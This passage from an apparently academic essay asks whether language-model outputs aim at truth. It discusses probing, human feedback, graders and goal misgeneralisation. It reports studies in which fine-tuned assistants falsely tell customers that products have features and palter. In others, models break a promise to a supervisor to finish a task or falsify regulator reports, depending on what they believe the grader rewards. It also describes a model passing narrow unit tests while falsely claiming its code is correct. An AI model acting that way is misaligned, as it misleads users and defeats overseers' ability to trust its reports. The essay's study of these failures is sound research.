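Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that training on prediction would produce a signal for truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements. Suppose that half of all writers get every fact right, that the other half are right only half the time, and that each text contains two statements. A model that cannot tell whether the first statement is true should give the second a 75 per cent chance of being true. A model that can tell should raise this to 83 per cent after a true statement and lower it to 50 per cent after a false one, because only the second group of writers makes mistakes. If each statement has one true version and one false version, being able to tell reduces the average loss on the second statement from 0.56 to 0.51 nats.

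Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network learned in two phases. It first memorised individual facts in a few steps, and only much later began to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained models. A selection-based theory needs this kind of result, because the ability to separate true statements from false ones helps explain why training kept the weights responsible for it. However, the network can only compare a statement with what it has memorised. If it has memorised that bats are blind, it will treat a zoologist who correctly says that bats can see as unreliable.

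*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic recent study, suggests that a model contains many such directions. The researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored above 0.95 within each kind and also transferred well between kinds. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting flattery, in which a model changed its answer to a science question after a user claiming relevant expertise gave a different one.

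When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on every kind of example together, it worked on all of them, so there is at least one general direction, but it is doubtful that the model uses it. On 1,024 factual questions, pushing a smaller model's activations along domain-specific directions made correct answers slightly more probable relative to wrong ones, on average. Pushing them along the general direction had the opposite effect. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. They also note that a test of factual questions may have favoured the directions that came from factual statements. By Williams's standard, the domain-specific directions have a better claim to be representations of truth, though their effects were small.

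### Whether a network contains propositions

A direction that separates true sentences from false ones does not by itself represent what any of those sentences means. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that models confidently state falsehoods because they have no internal representations of propositions, the things that are true or false. He defines a proposition by its role, as a discrete unit that can combine with others, has a definite truth value or probability, and can be found and changed independently of the rest. Something in the model's training or design must also link it to a checkable state of affairs. In his view, models represent meaning at the level of tokens, which are neither true nor false.

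Mácha therefore regards Coelho Mollo and Millière's project as futile. Even if every word in a model were properly connected to the world, the model could combine the words into a false sentence. He also cites attempts to correct single facts. When researchers edited a model to give Windhoek as the capital of Namibia, it became less likely to give Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the model stored these facts as separate propositions, correcting one would not affect the other.

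The point about combination is true but does not count against content, since a sentence must have content to be false. The editing results show that models store facts untidily. But if someone stretches a map printed on rubber to put one town in the right place, the neighbouring towns will shift, and the map will still represent them, only less accurately. Mácha himself accepts that probing studies have found directions associated with factual content, and that models represent simple propositions spread over a vast number of vectors. His requirement that each proposition be separately adjustable is a sensible goal for engineers, but it is too strict as a condition for having content.

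Mácha has a better argument against the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggests that the best possible prediction of text may require mostly true beliefs about the world. Mácha replies that the most probable statement is often not the true one, so a statistically optimal system needs no such beliefs. He is right that such a system should often say something false, such as "Bats are blind." But knowing the facts may still be the best way to work out which statements are probable, including the false ones.

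### Predicting a liar

Suppose a corpus contains lectures by a zoologist and stories about a zookeeper who knows just as much about animals but always lies. A model has to predict what each of them says about bats. One efficient way to do this is to have one internal state for the fact and another for the speaker's honesty, and to reverse the fact when the liar speaks. The table shows what such a model would predict if its state for the fact were true and if it were false.

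| Internal state | The zoologist speaks | The liar speaks |
|---|---|---|
| "Bats can see" (true) | "can see": true, and matches the text | "are blind": false, and matches the text |
| "Bats are blind" (false) | "are blind": false, and doesn't match the text | "can see": true, and doesn't match the text |

Both predictions succeed if the internal state is true and fail if it is false, even though in each case one predicted sentence is true and the other is false. Training on such a corpus can therefore select the internal state for being true while selecting the outputs for matching the text. The state would have the function of tracking the truth about bats, and would malfunction if it misrepresented them. The output "Bats are blind" would perform its function whenever it matched the text, despite being false. Williams describes a similar case, in which a model starts from the real capitals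 and then shifts its answer away from the truth to imitate someone who is bad at geography.

This also changes what the state is about on consumer theories such as Millikan's. On these theories, a state that serves only to predict the word "blind" is about text. But the mechanism that reverses facts when predicting a liar's words, and leaves them unchanged when predicting a zoologist's, succeeds only if the state it receives is accurate about bats, so on these theories the state is about bats.

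The example depends on both speakers knowing the facts. If the zoologist and the liar both believed the folklore, a state that represented bats as blind would better predict what both of them say, and training would favour it. Strictly speaking, such a state tracks whatever well-informed writers believe. Their beliefs match the truth only on some subjects, which is a good reason to accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's restriction to limited domains.

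It is uncertain how far real models work like this. Ying and colleagues report a finding by Long and colleagues that when a model is explicitly instructed to deceive, probes track the answer it was told to give rather than the facts. If the model kept one stable state for each fact and reversed it only at the end, a good probe should have been able to read the fact throughout. But the probes may have missed such a state. In the experiments on flattery, probes trained on factual statements did badly, but probes trained on examples of flattery could distinguish the answers a model had changed to please the user from those it had kept. So something in the network encoded the difference, even if it was not a general signal for truth.

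Two models with the same objective and corpus could predict the liar's text in different ways, one using the facts about bats and the other using the liar's favourite phrases. Their internal states would then have different contents and functions, but the outputs of both would still have the function of matching the text. This example refutes the stronger thesis that the objective also fixes what the states inside a model are for, but not the *determination thesis*, which concerns only outputs.

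## What human feedback and correctness rewards select for

A pretrained model that continues a liar's speech with "Bats are blind" is doing what it was trained to do, even if it internally represents the fact accurately. Fine-tuning can change what the model is trained to do. If it gives the same sentence in answer to a zoo visitor's question, a rater who knows the sentence is false will mark it down, and training will make that answer less likely. Several philosophers conclude that a fine-tuned model's outputs can aim at truth even if a pretrained model's outputs do not.

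### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on how developers collect human feedback. The developers choose prompts that could draw out bad answers, including factual questions with only one true answer, and the model answers each prompt several times. Workers then rank the answers by explicit norms, which typically include honesty or truthfulness as well as helpfulness and harmlessness. The rankings, and therefore the reward, depend partly on whether the answers fit the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this process gives the model the function of producing true statements. On their view, a false answer is a failure to perform that function, however often the model gives one. They compare the model to prey animals that, like the beavers, often raise false alarms.

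The argument also covers internal states. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that states that help the model give true answers persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry helps the model succeed.

Williams argues that pretraining doesn't depend on whether a likely continuation is false, but human raters' judgements do. Fine-tuning therefore tends to select against false or incoherent outputs *because* they are false or incoherent. In Sober's toy example, truth during pretraining is like the balls' green colour, which only accompanies the property being selected for. During fine-tuning it is like their size, which is that property. If Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków, the answer "Warsaw" would then be a failure.

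Fine-tuning need not build much new. Consider the model that predicts what a lying zookeeper will say by storing the fact about bats and reversing it when the liar speaks. Well-informed raters will penalise reversed answers when the chatbot speaks in its own voice. Training could stop the reversal in those answers without changing the stored fact, and the output would then acquire the function that the internal state already had.

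Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use a similar argument to decide which models have beliefs. They grant that a pretrained model may represent the world, but hold that its states are defective only if they make its predictions worse, so a simpler, inaccurate picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text best. On their view, fine-tuning for truthfulness can make truth the standard for these states, and so make them beliefs. Their claim about pretraining is too strong, because prediction can favour a state for being accurate, as in the case of the lying zookeeper. But they are right that prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate picture.

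Their view implies that there is no reason to require consistency from a model whose task is to match the internet, since the internet contradicts itself. But if a model's function is to say true things, then whenever it makes two contradictory statements, at least one is a failure, because they can't both be true.

They also suggest that pretraining on text that is true by design, not by accident, could have the same effect as fine-tuning. A selection-based theory can agree, although on that theory the developers' intentions don't matter in themselves. If curators removed "Bats are blind" from the corpus because it is false, its falsity helps to explain why the model assigns it a low probability, which it wouldn't if the corpus just happened not to contain the sentence.

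Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and not the reason language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their outputs are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in their blog post that fine-tuning has since become increasingly central to what models can do. The objection also has a more basic weakness, because a process that contributes little to a skill can still contribute a great deal to its function. An actor who becomes a museum guide learned to speak fluently in the theatre, but her false statements about exhibits count as mistakes because of her new job.

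Grindrod's point has more force against the claim about internal states, since many of these arose in pretraining. On the retention account of function, these states could still gain a new function by surviving a process that would have changed them if they had led to false answers. As with the network made by chance, two models with identical weights could then differ in function. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if a model happened to reach a fine-tuned model's weights through pretraining alone, it would lack whatever contents the fine-tuned model gained from fine-tuning.

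### Truth or the raters' beliefs

Raters compare an answer with what they think about bats, not with bats. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue that the internal features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of outputs. The claim about fine-tuning can be defended with the same test that counted against truth in pretraining:

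1. Fine-tuning keeps the states that lead to answers raters approve of.
2. Where facts are concerned, raters approve of answers that agree with their beliefs.
3. If the facts changed and the raters' beliefs did not, training would keep the same states. If the beliefs changed and the facts did not, it would keep different ones.
4. So fine-tuning selects for agreement with the raters' beliefs, and the states represent those beliefs.

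Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that a language model derives its connection to the world from its raters. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that lack language and that natural selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu thinks it loses its explanatory force when the selection is for linguistic adequacy. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

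Hofweber and colleagues concede that human feedback may connect a model only to what the rater believes. They add that a camera may likewise connect a model only to how things look, and that philosophers have long raised the same worry about human perception.

The third step of the argument applies well to folklore but less well to facts that everyone can check. Raters' beliefs about the capital of France, for example, would change if the capital did. The fourth step also conflates two conclusions. One is that the model's states are about beliefs, so that the state behind "Bats are blind" means that people think bats are blind. The other is that the states are about bats, and that training keeps them when people agree with them.

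The second conclusion fits what raters do. They would approve of "Bats can see", "Their eyes work well" and "No, that's a myth" because all three reject the folklore that bats are blind, even though they share almost no words. Similarly, a pupil may get marks only for answers her teacher believes, but when she writes that Paris is the capital of France, she is writing about France, not her teacher. The comparison is imperfect, since the pupil can also check a map or visit Paris, but it shows that a state can depend on other people's beliefs without being about those beliefs.

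On the question of aim, however, the second conclusion is as damaging as the first. If training keeps statements about bats because raters agree with them, a false statement that raters believe still does what training kept it for. The objection can therefore succeed against the claim that the outputs aim at truth even if it fails against the claim that they are about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* does not take this to show that LLMs lack competence, and argues that understanding, at least, does not require representations directed at the world.

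### When most raters share the error

Suppose pretraining has left a model with a probability of 30 per cent for "Bats can see" and 70 per cent for "Bats are blind", and that the reward for each answer is the fraction of raters who approve of it. The standard objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by *β*, for drifting away from the pretrained model. With only two possible answers, the best probability *p* for "Bats can see" is the one at which a further increase would gain as much reward as it cost in drift:

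$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{r_{\text{see}} - r_{\text{blind}}}{\beta}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the pretrained probability, 0.3, and the two values of *r* are the rewards. The table uses a *β* of 0.1.

| Raters who know that bats can see | Reward for "can see" | Reward for "are blind" | Best probability of "can see" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
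| 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 96% |

Pretraining reproduces the proportions of opinion in the text, whereas feedback of this kind exaggerates the majority opinion among raters. If 70 per cent of raters believe the folklore, the model should give it a probability above 99 per cent. If 70 per cent know it is false, their feedback can nearly eliminate it, even if pretraining had made it the likelier answer. A lower *β* makes both effects stronger.

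This doesn't yet settle the function of the model's answers, because training favours a mechanism based on its effects across many questions. Suppose the raters know the truth about 90 of 100 questions and share a mistaken belief about each of the other ten. A mechanism that always gives the true answer will earn approval 90 times, while one that gives whatever the raters believe will earn it 100 times. Training will therefore favour the second mechanism if the network can learn it.

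But the network may have no way to tell which mistakes its raters share. The first mechanism may then survive, and if it does, it will be because its answers were true on subjects where raters could recognise the truth. "Bats can see" is therefore a success by that mechanism's function, even though the raters marked it down. Either mechanism could operate without *reward-seeking*, in which a model conditions its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

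Which mechanism survives may depend on what the network learned to represent before anyone rated its answers. If so, two models trained with the same corpus, raters and questions could still give answers with different functions because they started from different random weights. That would be a counterexample to the *determination thesis*, even in its wide sense, but so far it is only a possibility.

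### Whether truth carries a gradient

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, is harsher about human feedback, arguing that the ratings measure fluency, helpfulness and tone. None of these encodes truth, so "truth carries no gradient". A model with no shipping data, when asked when a parcel will arrive, replies that it should take three to five business days. A coding assistant, when asked for code that uses an invented library, FastJSON, supplies some and praises the library's speed. DeVilling thinks models do this because raters penalise refusals and admissions of uncertainty, and argues that the result is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, without any intention to deceive.

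A simple calculation shows when the claim about gradients is correct. Suppose a model chooses between a true answer and a false one, and that a score *s* fixes the probability of the true answer as *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). Leaving out the penalty for drift, the slope of the expected reward *R* is

$$\frac{dR}{ds} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}})$$

The slope is zero only if raters reward the true answer and the false one equally. They may well do so in the parcel case, since a rater who cannot see the shipping data cannot tell the right date from a wrong one and can judge only how the answer sounds. In the bat case, at a starting probability of 0.3, the slope is −0.084 if 70 per cent of raters believe the folklore and +0.084 if 70 per cent know better. So human feedback can produce a gradient toward the truth, but the gradient points away from it when most raters are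 wrong.

Some of DeVilling's own material fits this better than it fits the general claim. DeVilling reports that explicitly rewarding "I don't know" makes models more truthful, though people then find them less helpful, and recommends training raters to penalise unjustified assertions. That training would not help if human feedback could not favour truthfulness. DeVilling also cites a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to medical questions over physicians' answers for their quality and empathy. The study did not evaluate accuracy separately, so it shows that people can prefer an answer without checking it, but it does not show that they are indifferent to whether the answer is true.

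DeVilling is more persuasive about how models express confidence. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with an internal confidence of 70 per cent, and 35 of them are right. Its confidence is calibrated, but if it states every answer without qualification, people who trust it will be misled 15 times. A reward that counts only correct answers won't change this, because it doesn't reward the model for warning that an answer might be wrong. Rewarding a model for reporting its own uncertainty would train it for honesty as well as truth.

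### An assistant rewarded for satisfied customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined models whose fine-tuning rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In their main experiment, set in a virtual shop, the assistant has a list of each product's attributes, which may be incomplete. The customer sees only the price and asks about a particular feature, such as whether a device supports 5G.

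The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, varying the information about the cheapest of the three products. In one version the assistant is told that this product has the feature the customer wants, in another that it does not, and in the third it is not told either way. Customers are happiest if the cheapest product has what they want, so in the last two versions pleasing them conflicts with telling them the truth. Another language model classified the assistant's statements as positive, negative or uncertain. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, one of Meta's smaller models, before and after fine-tuning.

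| The assistant's information | Claims the product has the feature | Leaves it uncertain | Claims it lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not stated | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Fine-tuning made the assistant say far more often that the product had the feature, whatever it had been told. This improved its accuracy when the product had the feature and sharply reduced it when the product didn't. Its answers still depended partly on the facts, since it denied the feature in about a quarter of the cases where the product lacked it. Liang and colleagues measured the association between information and claims with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found that it fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

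To test whether the model had become confused about the products, the researchers also asked about the feature in a multiple-choice question and used the probability of the first token of the model's reply as a measure of its belief. These beliefs stayed largely intact, which suggests that the model still mostly represented the facts correctly but had become less likely to report them.

Liang and colleagues express this kind of indifference as a number, the *Bullshit Index*. Let *b* be the model's measured belief in a statement, between 0 and 1, and let *y* be 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

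$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where *μ*<sub>1</sub> is the average belief in the statements that the model claims are true, *μ*<sub>0</sub> the average belief in those it claims are false, *σ* the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* the fraction of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims.

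Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it affirms the first and last and denies the other two, its average belief is the same for the statements it affirms and those it denies, so the index is 1. A flatterer that affirms the first three gets about 0.35. A consistent liar, which denies the first two and affirms the others, also gets about 0.01, but with a negative *r*, which agrees with Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. The index measures something closer to honesty than to truthfulness, since it compares the model's claims with its beliefs rather than the facts.

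The measure of belief has a weakness, because an answer to a multiple-choice question is an output too. Hofweber and colleagues propose a similar measure, in which a model's degree of belief is the probability that it says yes divided by the probability that it says either yes or no. A model that says yes 60 per cent of the time, says no 20 per cent of the time and otherwise avoids the question has a degree of belief of 0.75. They warn that such measures will fail for a model that has learned to lie. But if the shop assistant had learned to lie to everyone, its multiple-choice answers should have shifted as much as its sales talk did. The contrast suggests that accurate information was still available inside the network and that fine-tuning had reduced its influence on what the assistant told customers.

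This experiment applies Williams's causal argument to a reward with the opposite effect. A customer who sees only the price can't reject a false "yes" for being false. If the device had supported 5G, the same answer would have pleased the customer just as much. Fine-tuning therefore selected for pleasing claims, and it gave those claims no function that they would fail to perform by being false. This result applies to immediate satisfaction as a reward, not to human feedback in general. Customers who rated the answer after a month with the device would have had a reason to mark it down.

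Liang and colleagues also built a wider test, with 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, and found that fine-tuning on human feedback made *paltering* more frequent and more harmful. An adviser palters by saying, truthfully, that a fund has had strong returns while leaving out its high risks. Rewarding truth would not prevent this, since every sentence is true. People also find such faults hard to identify. Human participants who were asked to look for several kinds of bullshit agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. If raters can't agree on whether an answer is misleading, their ratings will not give a clear training signal against misleading answers.

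### Checking answers against something other than an opinion

Developers can rely less on raters' beliefs by giving raters reference material, comparing answers with a stored key, or having a program test the output. In each case, the property that determines the reward is only a proxy for truth, and the selection test is whether training would keep the proxy or the truth if the two differed.

| Source of the reward | What sets the reward | A case where it departs from truth | What earns the reward |
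|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's approval | What the rater believes and likes | The rater believes the folklore | "Bats are blind" |
| A rater with an encyclopedia | What the rater finds in it | Poland has moved its capital since publication | "Warsaw" |
| A stored answer | A match with the key | Whoever wrote the key believed the folklore | "Bats are blind" |
| A unit test | The program's results on chosen inputs | The program fails on other inputs | The faulty program |
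| A proof checker | Whether each step follows the rules | The formal statement doesn't say what people meant | A valid proof of the wrong theorem |

Reference material helps most with errors that are common among the public and rare among experts. Suppose again that 70 per cent of raters believe the folklore, but that nine in ten of them change their minds after looking it up. Only 7 per cent will then reward "Bats are blind". On the same assumptions as before, the best probability for "Bats can see" rises from 0.8 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. Raters may still prefer a confident answer to a cautious one, since they can't look up how an answer should sound in an encyclopedia.

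Grading against a stored answer removes the rater's taste from the reward, so flattery doesn't increase it. As in pretraining, a program compares the output with something a person wrote earlier. But people write "Bats are blind" on the internet for many reasons, whereas whoever writes an answer key tries to include only what is true. The reward therefore depends more directly and reliably on the truth about bats, though still only through the key writer's beliefs. If the key contains only final answers, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached them, so a model that makes two arithmetical mistakes that cancel out still gets full marks.

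Unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and check the results, differ from all of these in that the relevant fact has its effect *after* the model has produced its output. When the test runs, what the program actually does determines part of the reward, whatever anyone believes about it. In this respect the program's behaviour is like the frog's food, which affects the frog after the signal as well as before it.

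A reward for passing a test covers only the inputs in that test, and a person still has to decide what the right results are. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and the test tries 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that counts every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass, although it is wrong about 1900. If the model adds that its program works for all years, that claim is false, but the model still receives the full reward.

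A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, leaves the smallest gap between what is rewarded and what is true. If the checker has no faults, everything it accepts follows from the axioms, for all cases and not just a sample. But the formal statement can still be a wrong translation of the original question. Someone who wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to write "primes" in the formal version, will get a proof that every such number is the sum of two numbers, which is trivial. The model's proof would be valid, but it would be false to claim that it settled the original question.

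The argument from fine-tuning is therefore strongest in formal mathematics, where a checker can tie the reward to a theorem's truth without relying on a rater's opinion. No such checker exists for claims about bats. Training on proofs could preserve a general mechanism that makes the model's statements depend on what it represents as true, and this might also govern its answers about animals. It could equally preserve skills that operate only on formal proofs, which would leave the model's answer to the zoo visitor unchanged.

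## When a trained model pursues something other than its objective

A model trained with a proof checker earns reward only for valid proofs, so the validity of its proofs helps explain why training kept its weights. It doesn't follow that the model tries to prove true theorems, since it might be trying to get past the checker or not trying to do anything. An output can aim at truth because of its own function or because of a goal that guides the system producing it, and selection history bears directly only on the function.

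A person's motive can likewise differ from the purpose of their job. A magazine may employ a fact-checker to catch false statements, though all she wants is the editor's approval. If she passes the false claim that bats are blind because the editor believes it, she fails at her job even though she gets the approval she wanted.

### Learned optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an early account of this gap for neural networks. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody or something optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because a designer chose its shape for that, but the cap has no goal because it doesn't optimise for anything. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if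 it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its internal workings and can't be settled from its behaviour alone.

Training is a search through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues considered what would happen if this search found a network that runs a search of its own. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Programmers write down the training objective, but the network's own objective is whatever led to good results in training. The researchers compare this with evolution, which favoured organisms that spread their genes and yet produced people who decide not to have children.

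In their example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would go to the furniture instead of a door.

### The agent that ran right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of what they call *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was meant to pursue. One demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.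 When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so the agent's score alone would not reveal the failure. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels. A program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5 per cent, and the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding lava and monsters.

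More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

The original agent may not have had a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since running right could be a habit that involves no search. Langosco and colleagues use a weaker, behavioural standard. They ask whether assuming that the agent pursues some reward predicts its movements better than treating it as a device that pursues nothing. A chatbot could meet this standard for truth-telling without containing anything that searches for true sentences.

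### What a record of rewards leaves open

Training uses a finite number of cases. Let *a<sub>g</sub>*(*x*) be the action that best serves goal *g* in case *x*, and *a<sub>h</sub>*(*x*) the action that best serves goal *h*. If these actions are the same in all *N* training cases, the total rewards are the same too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(x_i, a_g(x_i)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(x_i, a_h(x_i)\big)$$

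More training cases make no difference unless some of them distinguish between the goals a model might be pursuing. Suppose a program grades a zoo's chatbot against an answer key, and the key is right about every question in the training set. The chatbot could then earn full marks by pursuing the truth, agreement with the person who wrote the key, or the reward itself. The table shows which cases would distinguish between them.

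| Case | Pursues truth | Pursues agreement with the key's writer | Pursues reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is right | "Bats can see" | "Bats can see" | "Bats can see" |
| The writer believes the folklore | "Bats can see" | "Bats are blind" | "Bats are blind" |
| The writer knows better but mistyped the key | "Bats can see" | "Bats can see" | "Bats are blind" |

Adding cases of the second or third kind would distinguish the goals, but it would also penalise the model that pursues truth.

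This counts against the *determination thesis* when aims come from goals, because something other than the reward must settle which goal a model acquires. It doesn't refute the thesis, because the thesis is about pairs of actual models, and Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved consistently across random seeds. Whatever made running right easier to learn than coin-seeking had the same effect each time. Agents trained with and without randomly placed coins do form a pair that refutes the narrow version, since the formula gave 10 points for the coin in both cases. This pair doesn't refute the wide version, because the levels differed.

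Refuting the wide version would require two models that learned different goals from the same data and grader. Existing results only suggest that this can happen. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents in its mazes mostly followed shape over colour. But the two studies used different mazes and objects, so this is not a controlled comparison.

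Brown and Young's main result concerns training in stages, which is also how developers make chatbots. They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or first one and then another, and recorded which objects the agents chose in new mazes. Agents trained in two stages continued to favour features of the earlier object, even features that the second stage never rewarded. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The last objective therefore doesn't fix the goal by itself. However, Brown and Young could predict the agents' choices fairly accurately from the whole sequence of training, which gives some support to the view that the whole sequence is the objective.

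Selected functions are less affected when a model pursues something other than its objective. The CoinRun program awarded points for touching the coin, not the wall beside it, so training kept the habit of running right because it led to the coin. On a selection-based theory, running right therefore has the function of reaching the coin. An agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level fails at that function, even though it succeeds at what it is pursuing. If another agent learned to look for coins, its movements would have the same function but a different goal.

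The argument is weaker for language models because their answers could differ in function as well as in goal if human feedback preserved different mechanisms in different models.

### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that an agent trained on reward need not come to pursue reward, because reward strengthens the processing that led to it. If you enjoy eating pizza with friends, the reward in your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Those thoughts are about pizza and friends, not about reward. Similarly, if a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever processing got the rubbish into the bin. On Turner's account, the robot is likely to pursue reward for its own sake only if thoughts about reward were already guiding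 its actions, so that training could strengthen them.

One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness without making them pursue it. Turner also argues that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching red objects when the target is the only red object around. By Sober's test the second claim is wrong, because the redness only accompanies what the program rewards. But Turner's conclusion about goals depends only on the weaker claim that such training doesn't favour agents that pursue reward over agents that pursue the target.

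*When is reward ever the optimization target* records a disagreement from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later restricted the essay to methods that adjust an agent's choices directly, without using a model of its surroundings to plan. The essay also excludes systems that start as pretrained language models. This is a serious gap for the present question because pretraining includes text about graders and rewards. A language model can therefore produce thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training can strengthen them.

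### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's beliefs about the grader to test whether the model pursues the grader's approval. A *reward-seeking* model's behaviour should change with those beliefs.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that describe a world in which a claim about what the grader likes is true. Stating the claim in a prompt would be unreliable, because a capable model may recognise a test. The documents state what various parties prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model cannot simply imitate what it reads.

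Changing one belief is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. Each set of documents therefore gives the grader and another party opposite preferences. The other party is the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers train one copy of the model on a world where the grader prefers feature *f* and the other party prefers its opposite, and a second copy on the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy's output has feature *f*, then

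$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{other party prefers } f)$$

If the first copy uses *f* 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model's choices favour the other party. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0 per cent can't fall much further and a rate near 100 per cent can't rise much further.

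They began with style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks around text in Python code. They tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on some other tests.

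The researchers then did the same with honesty. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set said the reverse. In one test, the model needs a tool to finish a programming task, but can get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

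| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The 87 per cent figure is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents. The experiment therefore made a model that usually broke its promises keep them, rather than making an honest model break them. It did this by convincing the model that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

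In a second test, which bears more directly on truth, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The beliefs again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one. When such a model files an accurate report, it may do so because it expects a reward for accuracy.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose preferences they knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems the method identified the right party each time. On three other tests it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader, possibly because that version had learned its preference less firmly.

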